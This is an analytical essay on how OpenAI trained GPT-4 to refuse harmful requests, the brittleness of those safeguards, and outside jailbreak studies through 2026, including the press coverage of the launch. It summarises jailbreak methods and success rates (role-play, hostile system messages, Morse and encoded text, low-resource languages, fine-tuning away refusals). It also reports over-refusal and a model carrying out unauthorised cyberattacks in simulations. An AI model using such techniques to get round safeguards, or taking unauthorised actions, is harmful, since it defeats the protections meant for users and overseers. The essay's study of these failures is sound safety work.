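OpenAI first filtered GPT-4's pre-training data. It used classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, and a list of words to find and remove documents likely to contain inappropriate erotic content. Erotic content is the only category OpenAI names here, and removing it doesn't address other risks, such as a model trained on chemistry texts learning some information useful for poisoning people. OpenAI had to rely on later training to stop the model from sharing that information.

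Next, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate sample responses that human trainers had written to prompts. It also mixed in synthetic refusals in the style it wanted. These samples prepared the model for reinforcement learning, which can only reward responses that the model produces. GPT-4 had to produce some short, plain refusals before OpenAI could reward them.

Trainers also ranked several responses to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train the reward model, whose scores guided the reinforcement learning.

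None of this produces refusals by itself, because a labeller asked only which answer is more helpful might well choose one that explains how to commit a crime. OpenAI therefore told its contractors to reward refusals of certain requests, and to reward appropriate responses to sensitive ones, such as questions about medicine or law.

### "Still quite brittle"

OpenAI wrote that RLHF, which trains a model on human preferences, made its models "significantly safer". In the next sentence, it wrote that the models were "still quite brittle" after this training and sometimes misbehaved on prompts where the instructions to labellers were underspecified.

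The weakness follows from the training method. If the instructions don't cover a kind of request, one labeller may prefer a refusal and another a full answer. The reward model then learns an average of their guesses, and GPT-4 is trained to give answers that score highly on the reward model.

OpenAI described the same problem more briefly in the technical report, where it called models after RLHF "brittle on unsafe inputs" and gave examples of both excessive compliance and excessive refusal. An early version of GPT-4 gave a general overview of the steps when asked how to create a bomb. An early version also refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, explaining that it was programmed not to help people obtain illegal or harmful products. The later version refused the bomb question and answered the cigarette question with a list of places to buy them and a warning about smoking. OpenAI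 cautioned that the model's responses vary and might not always match the ones it printed for the cigarette question.

The phrase "still quite brittle" refers to "our models" in general and comes before OpenAI's account of the further measures it took, so it describes the problem that those measures were meant to reduce. OpenAI's judgement of the mitigations as a whole is the abstract's milder phrase, "brittle in some cases". Quoting "still quite brittle" as a verdict on the GPT-4 that customers received overstates OpenAI's admission.

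The order of the account can also mislead, because OpenAI applied the most important of the further measures, the rule-based reward model, during RLHF's reinforcement learning rather than after it.

### Grading responses against a rubric

A rule-based reward model is a GPT-4 classifier that grades a response against written rules. OpenAI didn't train it specially for the job. It gives GPT-4 the response, a rubric written by a person and, optionally, the prompt that led to the response. GPT-4 then chooses the category that fits. A simple rubric has four:

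- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- a response that contains disallowed content
- a safe response that isn't a refusal

The grade determines the extra reward for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones.

The sample rubric in the card is much more detailed, with options lettered from A to R. The grader first decides whether the response is a refusal, whether it gives reasons and whether it contains harmful content. To qualify for option A, a response must consist of an apology starting with "I", such as "I'm sorry", and a statement that the model can't comply. It must not mention safety, laws or OpenAI's policies.

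In OpenAI's printed example, GPT-4 gave an A to a refusal that opens with "My apologies", which strictly speaking breaks the rule about how the apology starts. The slip is harmless, but it shows that the "rules" in a rule-based reward model are instructions to a language model, which can apply them less strictly than ordinary code would.

OpenAI wrote several rubrics for the kinds of content it wanted to control. Most of the training prompts came from real use of its products, with users' consent. OpenAI sorted them into categories with the help of GPT-4, its moderation classifier and human reviewers. It added prompts written by its red teamers, generated by models or taken from other datasets.

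The rubric's grade can conflict with the reward model's score. Suppose the reward model gives 3 points to fluent instructions for a crime and 1 point to a refusal (these numbers are invented). If the rubric adds 1 point for refusing, the instructions still score higher, 3 to 2, and training pushes GPT-4 towards giving them. If the rubric adds 3 points, the refusal scores higher, 4 to 3. OpenAI addressed these conflicts by rewriting some of the reward model's training data and calculating how much weight the rubric's grades needed.

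This is a sensible remedy for vague instructions because it replaces a labeller's guess with a stated rule. It can directly help only where OpenAI had written a rubric and had suitable prompts to train on. GPT-4 also acts as the grader, so if it fails to recognise harmful content, that content could earn the reward meant for a safe answer.

### Near misses and deliberate attacks

To stop GPT-4 from refusing anything that contained an alarming word, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into "boundary prompts", which are as close as possible to the originals but don't ask for disallowed content. For instance, a request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog might become a question about which garden plants are poisonous to dogs. OpenAI then used the rule-based reward models to make sure that GPT-4 didn't refuse these prompts.

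OpenAI acknowledged in the card that GPT-4 still tended to hedge. Some of OpenAI's early studies suggested that this may unexpectedly lead users to trust the model more, because it sounds careful. Users may also stop paying attention to its hedges and refusals over time.

Boundary prompts change what the user is asking for but keep the wording similar, whereas a jailbreak rewords the same request. Training on boundary prompts can therefore make GPT-4 more useful to honest users without making it any harder to jailbreak.

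In a separate step to counter jailbreaks, OpenAI asked labellers to try to get around the behaviour it wanted from GPT-4-launch and to rank the responses they got. It then trained on these rankings. OpenAI reported that this made the model more robust but "does not fully solve the problem" of jailbreaks leading to harmful content.

That sentence is the most specific admission in the account of refusal training because it concerns the one step aimed specifically at people who deliberately attack the model. It also describes the result of that step, while "still quite brittle" describes the situation beforehand. OpenAI gave no figure for how much the extra training helped, and wrote only that it had used data from earlier models to reduce the range of exploits that worked on GPT-4.

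### Mostly in English

In a footnote, OpenAI said it had designed, built and tested its mitigations and measurements mostly in English and from an American point of view. Most of the text for pre-training and alignment was also in English. OpenAI had some evidence that the safeguards carried over to other languages, but it hadn't tested this robustly.

As an example of an error, the system card describes a safeguard that classifies text as hateful although people in another culture wouldn't see it that way. GPT-4 might also make the opposite error and answer a request in another language that it would have refused in English, which matters more for misuse. OpenAI gave no rate for either error.

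The footnote is in tension with the research post, where OpenAI reported GPT-4's scores on a knowledge test translated into 26 languages. OpenAI had much better evidence that GPT-4 was useful in those languages than that it was safe.

### How much safer was the released version?

In the system card's introduction, OpenAI described GPT-4-launch as "significantly safer than GPT-4-early along these dimensions", referring to how easily someone could get various kinds of harmful content out of the model. It also wrote that the released version behaved much more safely in most cases. Outside experts had identified risks in many areas, and OpenAI reported that it had reduced the risk in many of these areas, although "many risks still remain".

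The clearest support for this comparison comes from pairs of responses to the same prompt. In one pair, an expert asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home from simple ingredients and kitchen supplies. GPT-4-early gave the steps and a chemical scheme, which OpenAI redacted from the technical report, while the 14 March version refused. That's a considerable improvement for anyone worried about amateurs with bad intentions.

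The pairs are hand-picked, so they can't show how often the mitigations worked, and the 82% figure is relative to GPT-3.5. OpenAI also charted how often its moderation classifier flagged models' responses to a difficult set of prompts, and wrote that it flagged GPT-4-launch much less often than earlier models. This gives the other figures some support because the responses were judged in a different way, though the chart can only count what the classifier recognises.

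The qualification "along these dimensions" is important because a model trained to refuse harmful requests can still produce stereotypes in response to innocent ones. OpenAI acknowledged this and said that neither refusals nor filtering the training data would be enough to fix problems such as a model's uneven performance.

The system card also pointed out that a refusal built into the model affects every product that uses the model, although what counts as safe depends on the product. The line "I will kill you" may be acceptable in a story but not from a children's chatbot.

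### The jailbreaks that still worked

Near the end of the card, OpenAI printed examples of two jailbreaks that had worked on GPT-4-launch, one in the user's message and the other in the system message. Both got the model to produce prejudiced content. OpenAI called the system-message attack "one of the most effective methods of ‘breaking’ the model currently", which is consistent with the warning in its research post.

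In response to the attack in the user's message, GPT-4 produced a refusal, then the content it had just refused to write, and finally a note that this content went against its programming. Refusal training evidently had some effect, but it didn't prevent the harm it was meant to prevent.

Two examples can't show how often such attacks worked, but OpenAI published them in enough detail for others to copy.

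In its conclusion OpenAI explained why training of this kind has a limit. Fine-tuning can change what a model does, OpenAI wrote, but the abilities of the pre-trained model, including its potential to generate harmful content, "remain latent". An attacker doesn't have to teach GPT-4 anything. The attacker only has to find an input on which the training to refuse doesn't take hold. (OpenAI also wrote there that "harmful content is not the source of risk". The phrase makes more sense with "only" before "source", so a word is probably missing.)

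### Other layers of defence

To avoid depending on refusals alone, OpenAI recommended several layers of defence: changes to the model, monitoring of how people use it, and products designed for safe use. The layers support one another, since a model that refuses most harmful requests leaves less for the monitoring to catch.

OpenAI used human reviewers and automated systems to enforce its usage policies by looking for content likely to break the rules. A user who repeatedly sent such requests could receive a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. OpenAI also investigated unusual traffic patterns from developers' programs to find new kinds of abuse. It offered developers some of its moderation classifiers to filter content in their own products.

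Penalties for repeated violations come too late to stop someone who gets what they want on the first try. But they make prolonged trial and error riskier, and many people find jailbreaks that way. Bans also don't depend on GPT-4 recognizing a harmful prompt, so a user who gets past the model may still be banned.

OpenAI also used GPT-4 in this layer. The model helped staff find gaps in their definitions of forbidden content and labelled examples for training new classifiers. According to OpenAI, this let it build classifiers for new kinds of content faster.

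OpenAI warned that the classifiers could make bias in moderation worse, for example by flagging a harmless love story as unsafe only because it has queer characters. It published no figures on how much abuse its monitoring caught or how often it punished people who had done nothing wrong. The card shows that GPT-4 had several layers of protection, but not how strong they were together.

OpenAI planned to improve the mitigations after the launch and expected to learn from real use, including from hostile system messages that it detected "early in the process of ramping up model access". The developer waitlist therefore had some value as a safety measure, because it gave OpenAI time to see attacks while fewer people could make them.

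For later models, OpenAI called for "extremely high degrees of reliability", the same higher standard as in its research post. It didn't claim that GPT-4's safeguards were that reliable, and it described the launch as a balance between reducing risk, allowing beneficial uses and learning from deployment. On that reasoning, brittle mitigations were acceptable in March 2023 because OpenAI judged that GPT-4 could do only limited harm, but they would not be acceptable on a more dangerous model.

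### A paragraph added after the launch

OpenAI has changed the system card since publishing it. The copy on its website now includes a paragraph about DALL·E 3, an image generator that it released later in 2023. In it, OpenAI reports that GPT-4 is inconsistent in what it refuses. In some circumstances, a user could get an image from DALL·E 3 by writing a request in Morse code that GPT-4 would refuse in English. OpenAI thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer, for being the first to identify the behaviour publicly and for reporting it to the company.

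This is an unusually clear example of brittleness. The request means the same thing in both forms, and GPT-4 can evidently decode the Morse code well enough to act on it, but it doesn't refuse the Morse version.

GeekWire reported that Jones, who worked at Microsoft, told the company on 1 December 2023 that he had found a vulnerability in DALL·E 3, and that he sent the details to OpenAI on 9 December. After hearing nothing, he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the image generator. He deleted the letter when his manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he do so.

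On 30 January 2024, Jones took his concerns to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated his report immediately and that his technique "does not bypass our safety systems". GeekWire didn't describe the technique, so it may not have been the one involving Morse code. In an undated account of his whistleblower case, AIWI wrote that OpenAI had met him to discuss his concerns and had "recently" thanked him publicly for the Morse code finding.

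OpenAI most likely added the paragraph after January 2024, when it was still publicly disputing Jones's earlier report. A stored copy of the card shows that the paragraph was there by May 2025. The card attached to the technical report on arXiv doesn't contain the paragraph, so it doesn't help narrow down the date.

There may have been other changes. The card originally gave eight months of work before the launch, but the website copy and the copy attached to the technical report both give six. The product page also gives six, so the eight may have been an error that OpenAI later corrected. The sentences on brittleness after RLHF and on the unsolved problem of jailbreaks are the same in both copies.

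## What did outside tests find?

Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test behind the 82% figure, because the company hadn't published the prompts. Researchers instead compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on their own prompts. GPT-4 usually did as well as GPT-3.5 or better when nobody was trying to trick it, but results were mixed on prompts meant to trick the models, and GPT-4 did worse in several of those tests.

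### The first weeks

Users were sharing jailbreaks for GPT-4 within a week of its release. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) cites a tweet in which the computer scientist Boaz Barak reported that Morse code worked. The tweet came months before OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in connection with DALL·E 3.

The public had in fact been using a form of GPT-4 before the launch, through Microsoft's Bing preview.

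The Bing preview is weak evidence about GPT-4's safety either way. Microsoft had customised its version, so a good or bad answer could have come from the model or from Microsoft's changes. OpenAI was still testing its own release version on 10 March, so Bing was probably running something different for most of the weeks before the launch. Without a count of failures, there is also no failure rate to compare with OpenAI's figures. The preview does show that people were using a version of GPT-4 before OpenAI had published its account of the risks.

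### A hundred false stories

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested OpenAI's safety claims within a week of the launch. For January's *Misinformation Monitor*, its analysts had given ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, leading prompts on 100 false narratives, such as the claim that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was staged. ChatGPT produced 80 of them (Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2023). In March, three analysts put the same prompts to GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, and it produced all 100 (Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster, 2023, in *Misinformation Monitor*).

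GPT-4 also included a disclaimer in 23 responses, compared with 51 for GPT-3.5. The analysts found GPT-4's false stories more detailed and more convincing.

The difference is unlikely to be a fluke. GPT-4 gave in on all 20 narratives that GPT-3.5 had refused, and the reverse never happened. If the models had been equally likely to give in, each disagreement would have been like a coin toss, and the chance of all 20 going against GPT-4 would have been

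(1/2)^20 ≈ 1 in a million

However, that calculation covers only these prompts, which were unusual. Many were requests to write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist or a propagandist. The Sandy Hook prompt also included an instruction to leave out any evidence against the theory. GPT-4 followed that instruction, while GPT-3.5 added a note that the theory had been debunked. NewsGuard therefore partly measured how well each model followed instructions. It also counted a response as misinformation even if the model went on to debunk the claim.

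NewsGuard had a commercial interest in the result. It took the narratives from Misinformation Fingerprints, a proprietary database that it licenses to other companies, and concluded that OpenAI hadn't effectively trained GPT-4 with data designed to limit misinformation, which is the kind of data NewsGuard sells. But it described its method and printed the full responses to five sample prompts, so readers could check some of the work. NewsGuard said that OpenAI didn't respond to its requests for comment. Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) brought the findings to a wider audience on 21 March.

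In these tests, GPT-4 handled requests for misinformation worse than GPT-3.5 did, which a reader of the product page wouldn't have expected. The results don't prove the 82% figure wrong, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the prompts behind it, if any, asked for misinformation.

After running its own tests, Popular Science went further in *OpenAI's newest ChatGPT update can still spread conspiracy theories*, calling OpenAI's claim of 40% more factual answers "potentially false". The evidence doesn't support that, since a model that writes a hoax on request may still answer an honest question correctly.

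### Ordinary prompts and hostile ones

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made a much broader comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering eight subjects that included toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and fairness. It used the versions dated 1 March and 14 March 2023 respectively, so its GPT-4 results apply to the model OpenAI launched.

The toxicity test took 1,200 harmless and 1,200 provocative snippets from RealToxicityPrompts, which OpenAI had also used. Each model continued every snippet 25 times, and an automated tool scored the results. A snippet counted as a failure if even one of the 25 continuations was toxic. This is a demanding test, because a model with a 1% chance of writing something toxic each time would fail on about 22% of the snippets.

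The researchers ran the test with an ordinary system message and again with a hostile one that encouraged offensive language.

| Snippets | System message | GPT-3.5 fails on | GPT-4 fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Ordinary | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Provocative | Ordinary | 32% | 31% |
| Harmless | Hostile | 99% | 100% |
| Provocative | Hostile | 98% | 100% |

GPT-4's failure rate is 75% lower than GPT-3.5's in the first row, roughly the improvement OpenAI advertised, but only 3% lower in the second. OpenAI's toxicity result isn't directly comparable, but the table shows how much a relative figure can depend on the tester's choice of prompts.

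With the hostile message, GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5, reversing the ranking. The gap was small because both models failed on almost everything. The reversal is clearer in the severity scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst continuation of a harmless snippet averaged 0.76 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues point out that these failure rates are higher than those of GPT-3, an older model without this kind of safety training. The largest version of GPT-3 failed on 31% of the harmless snippets. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-3 didn't receive the hostile message.

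GPT-4 had similar trouble in other parts of the study. It agreed with stereotypes more often than GPT-3.5 when a system message steered it towards them, and jailbreak prompts more easily misled it about whether an action was immoral. Wang and colleagues suggest, but do not show, that GPT-4 is more vulnerable because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. This fits with concerns they mention that system messages had little effect on GPT-3.5, which would have given it some accidental protection. The same explanation would account for much of what NewsGuard saw.

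In the study, GPT-4 was weaker than GPT-3.5 mainly when an attack took the form of an instruction. It coped better with text subtly altered to make a model misread it. It was also better overall at protecting personal information from earlier in a conversation, although it revealed private matters more readily under some of the prompts.

### Why refusal training fails

Wei and colleagues, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to explain why jailbreaks work at all. They proposed two causes.

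"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause of these failures competing objectives. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the other two. The system card had already described a weakness of this kind. It listed hostile system messages, which exploit the model's training to obey such messages, among the most effective ways to break the model.

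The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers a much wider variety of text than safety training does. GPT-4 can therefore understand some requests in forms that its safety training never included, such as Morse code, and it may answer them as if they were harmless. This explanation fits OpenAI's admission, in a footnote to the system card, that it had built and tested its mitigations mostly in English.

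The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They began with 32 harmful requests, taking all 16 examples from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapting the other 16 from Anthropic's red teaming. They tried 28 attacks on each request and labeled every response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They didn't grade the answers for accuracy, so a "successful" attack may have produced an inaccurate answer.

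| Type of attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo answers | GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None: a direct request | 3% | 3% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% |
| A hostile system message | 88% | 53% |
| A request in encoded text | 3% | 34% |
| At least one of the 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The two models did equally well in the top row, but this isn't evidence against the 82% claim, because the sample couldn't have detected the improvement OpenAI reported. It had only 32 requests, so 3% is a single request, and the developers had already used such examples to improve their safety training.

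GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5 at resisting the role-play prompt and the hostile system message. *DecodingTrust* found the opposite for hostile system messages, but it used different messages and measured offensive language rather than answers to harmful requests, so both results can be right. Together they rule out any general claim that GPT-4 was easier or harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5.

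The encoded requests show how a more capable model can be less safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, and 91% of its responses were unclear. GPT-4 understood them well enough to answer about a third. Attacks that combined several techniques also failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it couldn't follow them, but the best of these attacks got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests.

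To check that their attacks weren't merely tailored to 32 requests, the researchers tried the best three on 317 new requests, chosen because both GPT-4 and Claude refused them when asked directly. The best single attack worked on 93% of these, and at least one of the three worked on 96%. This is probably the clearest evidence from 2023 that a low failure rate on direct requests is a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks.

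The evidence for the two causes is more indirect. In one experiment, the researchers changed the key wording of two attacks that relied on competing objectives. One attack's success rate fell from 22% to 6% and the other's from 25% to zero, as their explanation predicts, but the first drop was only from seven requests to two. They also couldn't examine GPT-4's training data or inner workings. *Jailbroken* remains influential, although *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls its account a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for such failures aren't sufficiently understood.

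Claude's results suggest that fixing jailbreaks one at a time leaves a model open to others. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and none of the role-play attacks worked on it. It even refused a harmless request phrased as role play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked. OpenAI's admission that training against jailbreaks "does not fully solve the problem" seems accurate, and perhaps a little understated.

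Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because competing objectives come from how developers train models and each new ability gives safety training more to cover. They argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't block an encoded request it is unable to decode.

### Other languages and fine-tuning

OpenAI had some evidence that its safeguards carried over to other languages, but had not tested this robustly. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) did so by translating harmful requests from AdvBench, a public set, into languages with varying amounts of available training text.

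Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with nearly half in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could switch between several low-resource languages would have succeeded with about 79% of the requests. Success rates were lower in Hmong and Guarani, largely because GPT-4's responses were more often unclear, which is different from refusing.

In languages with a medium or large amount of text available, the success rate for harmful requests stayed below 15%. OpenAI was therefore partly right that the safeguards carried over, since they worked fairly well in widely used languages but badly in some others. A person who spoke only English could have used translation software to make requests in those weaker languages. There was at least one exception to the pattern. Requests about child sexual abuse material succeeded as often in the medium-resource languages as in the low-resource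 ones, because many of them succeeded in Thai.

OpenAI had also admitted that the pre-trained model's harmful abilities "remain latent" after safety training, which suggested that a small amount of further training might bring them back. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports that it did. Using only 340 examples and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, the researchers removed GPT-4's refusals with a success rate of up to 95%. The altered model remained about as useful as the original on standard tests.

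The study shows that fine-tuning could easily undo the model's refusal training, so whoever controlled access to fine-tuning also controlled access to the model without its refusals. It doesn't show that an ordinary ChatGPT user could have removed the refusals this way, because fine-tuning requires a separate kind of access. The finding doesn't contradict the system card, which explicitly left custom fine-tuning out of its assessment.

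### Jailbreak resistance in 2025 and 2026

Those results are for models from 2023, and developers have since added much stronger protection. The best public record of this change comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, often in partnership with their developers. It looks for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, dated 18 December 2025 (UK government, 2025), compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new attack. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

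The institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The progress was also uneven. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. This suggests that companies had concentrated their defences on the dangers that worried them most. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

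The institute also found that more capable models are hardly better at resisting attacks. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and the institute concluded that the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more. Wei and colleagues had predicted roughly this in 2023, based on three models.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year its experts found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyberattack request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that it worked over several turns when the model was acting as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards,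 but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version of them worked.

For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity, and widened its protection against universal jailbreaks that its automated red teaming had found. These changes seem to have helped. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and three rivals in the summer of 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking.

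| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are therefore two recent systems that withstood an outside test. FAR.AI warns against overinterpreting these results. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts, and a clean result on that sample can't rule out a weakness. Even if 3 in every 1,000 random attacks worked, a sample of 1,000 would contain no successful attack about 5% of the time. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and limited the time its experts had to adapt to each model. The UK institute's test is harder to withstand because its testers keep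 working on a single system for hours.

A model can also resist universal jailbreaks and still have narrower weaknesses. According to the security company F5, Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026 under US government controls after a report of a narrower jailbreak. Anthropic objected that every deployed model has such flaws. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests. The classifier also blocked some legitimate programming requests.

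OpenAI's newest public model may be harder to jailbreak than any of these, but the evidence so far comes mostly from the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. It mentions internal and external testing but gives no figures from the outside testers. In September, the UK institute published a test of Astra for a different danger, and found that the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations.

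## Whom did each statement address, and what reached them?

OpenAI didn't name an intended audience for any of its launch texts, so readers have to infer one. Instructions in the texts are the best evidence, because a company that tells developers to document a model's faults presumably expects developers to read the text. Placement and links are weaker evidence, since anyone could open any of these pages. Press coverage shows whom a statement reached, but they may not be the audience OpenAI intended.

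### Customers, programmers and specialists

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it concentrated on dangers in order to "motivate further work in safety measurement, mitigation, and assurance", which is work for specialists. In the conclusion, it encouraged "other developers of language models" to use several layers of defence, test models with real use in mind, look for dangerous abilities that nobody had predicted, and plan for sudden jumps in ability after release. (A customer can cause such a jump by, for example, prompting the existing model to reason step by step.) Very few organisations could follow this advice in 2023, and most of them were OpenAI's competitors.

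OpenAI also seems to have had policymakers and researchers in mind when it wrote the card. It asked for more research on several subjects, including how the public could influence models' behavior and how to test for abilities such as persuasion. It said that GPT-4's effect on jobs should be "a crucial consideration for policymakers and other stakeholders", and urged them not to focus too much on what current models could do. But its remarks to policymakers are mostly about automation. A policymaker who wanted to know about jailbreaks would have had to work through the account of training methods, which OpenAI wrote in the language of machine-learning engineers.

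In the card's section on overreliance, meaning too much trust in the model, OpenAI also advised companies building products on GPT-4 to give users detailed documentation of their system's capabilities and limitations, and to tell users to evaluate its outputs critically. It said they should "generally avoid misleading claims or implications", including any suggestion that the system is human. This advice was about how companies present a product to its users, rather than how a company such as OpenAI should announce a model.

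In the same section, OpenAI wrote that preventing overreliance "especially depends on downstream interventions by developers". It expected to inform developers, who would then inform their users. That works only if developers read the card and pass the warnings on, and a ChatGPT Plus subscriber had no outside developer to do so.

The product page addressed customers. OpenAI promised them "safer and more useful responses" and showed what other customers had built. The research post was for a more mixed readership. Altman linked to it for all his followers, and anyone could understand its opening about exam results. But much of the rest, such as the explanation of system messages and the API waitlist, was useful mainly to programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 is a safer and more useful ChatGPT that understands images* (2023) passed on details of this kind, including a price of $0.03 per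 thousand input tokens.

Programmers also got a livestream on launch day, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used GPT-4 to turn a photo of a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. According to MoFo's *GPT-4 Release*, a law firm briefing, Brockman told them that GPT-4 worked best alongside people who checked its work, and that it "is not perfect". Each audience therefore received some caveat. In its texts for programmers and specialists, OpenAI admitted that jailbreaks worked, but it used the phrase "adversarial prompts" with customers.

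### A forecast about publicity

OpenAI had also considered how its announcement might affect other AI companies. It was worried about "acceleration risk", the possibility that developers might race one another, let their safety standards slip and build more powerful systems sooner than they otherwise would. It recruited forecasters, chosen for their results in forecasting competitions, and asked them how measurable signs of acceleration would vary with features of the release such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI made money from the model.

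The forecasters predicted that several of these changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the launch by another six months, to about September 2023, and using a quieter communications strategy than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI reported the direction of these effects but not their size, and didn't say how many forecasters there were or how much they disagreed. It described its approach to such forecasts as "still experimental".

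OpenAI went ahead in March, and it's hard to call the launch quiet. The chief executive announced the model on Twitter, the president demonstrated it live, and the product page featured well-known customers. In Fortune, Guzman called the release "the latest salvo in an increasingly heated and fast-moving competition" and mentioned Google's plans to add similar technology to its office software. OpenAI said it feared this kind of race, but one journalist's description doesn't show that GPT-4 sped it up.

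OpenAI also showed some restraint by limiting access with a waitlist and a usage cap. Altman had tried to lower expectations too, saying in January that people were "begging to be disappointed", according to Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*. These measures may have reduced the excitement a little, but the launch was still far from quiet.

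OpenAI partly answered this objection in the card. It wrote that it had learned from recent releases that quiet publicity could have a limited effect, especially when a model offered new abilities that were easy to use. It didn't name the releases, but ChatGPT fits the description. Kahn recalled that ChatGPT had surprised almost everyone in November 2022 and then become a viral sensation.

That is a plausible reason for not relying on quiet publicity, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI rejected the delay, and OpenAI didn't give a reason. It did write that its concern about racing was one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch, so it may have thought that wait was long enough.

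OpenAI asked the forecasters about competition between developers, not whether GPT-4's safeguards were strong enough for release. Another six months might have given OpenAI time to improve those safeguards, but the forecast isn't evidence that they needed more work.

### What the first articles passed on

The table below covers six pieces published in the launch week. Two are by Fortune journalists. The others come from the trade publication The Decoder, the consumer site Digital Trends (Agomuoh, in *GPT-4 claims to be 40% better at producing ‘factual responses’*), the law firm, and the blog of the software developer Willison, whose entry is a quotation from the research post.

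| Piece | Readership | "Most aligned" | 82% figure | General caveat | Jailbreak caveat | Mentions system card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman | Business | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kahn | Business | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Decoder | Trade | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agomuoh | Consumer | No | Yes | Yes | Only "adversarial prompts", in a list | No |
| MoFo | Legal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
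| Willison | Developers | No | No | Yes | No | No |

This is a small, non-random sample, and it includes no wire service, although newspapers around the world reprint wire stories. Even a random sample of six could easily miss something. If a third of all articles had quoted the words "most aligned", the chance that none of the six would do so is

(2/3)^6 ≈ 9%

All six pieces include a general caveat and none repeats the "most aligned" claim, so the sample still counts against the simplest version of the story, in which journalists repeated OpenAI's boasts and dropped its warnings. Guzman quoted Altman's description of GPT-4 as "still flawed, still limited" but left out his claim that it was the most aligned. Fortune put "still limited" in its headline. The "most aligned" claim did reach people in other ways. Altman's followers could see his message directly, and OnMSFT embedded all of it,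 including the caveat.

The warnings in these articles were mostly about reliability. Their readers learned that GPT-4 invented facts, but only Kahn and the law firm explained that people could still bypass its safeguards. The law firm was also the only one to mention the system card. It had told its readers that OpenAI was a client, which might have made it lenient, and it did praise the company as "transparent" about GPT-4's limitations. But lawyers who advise on risk have good reason to read the details, and the firm's briefing also described "DAN", a character users had asked ChatGPT to play to get around its rules.

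Agomuoh's article reported the two figures in vaguer terms than OpenAI's, changing disallowed content to "negative content" and factual responses to "desired information". It also omitted that the figures came from OpenAI's internal evaluations, and treated the six months of safety work as the time it took to develop the model. The Decoder kept OpenAI's terms by quoting the product page directly.

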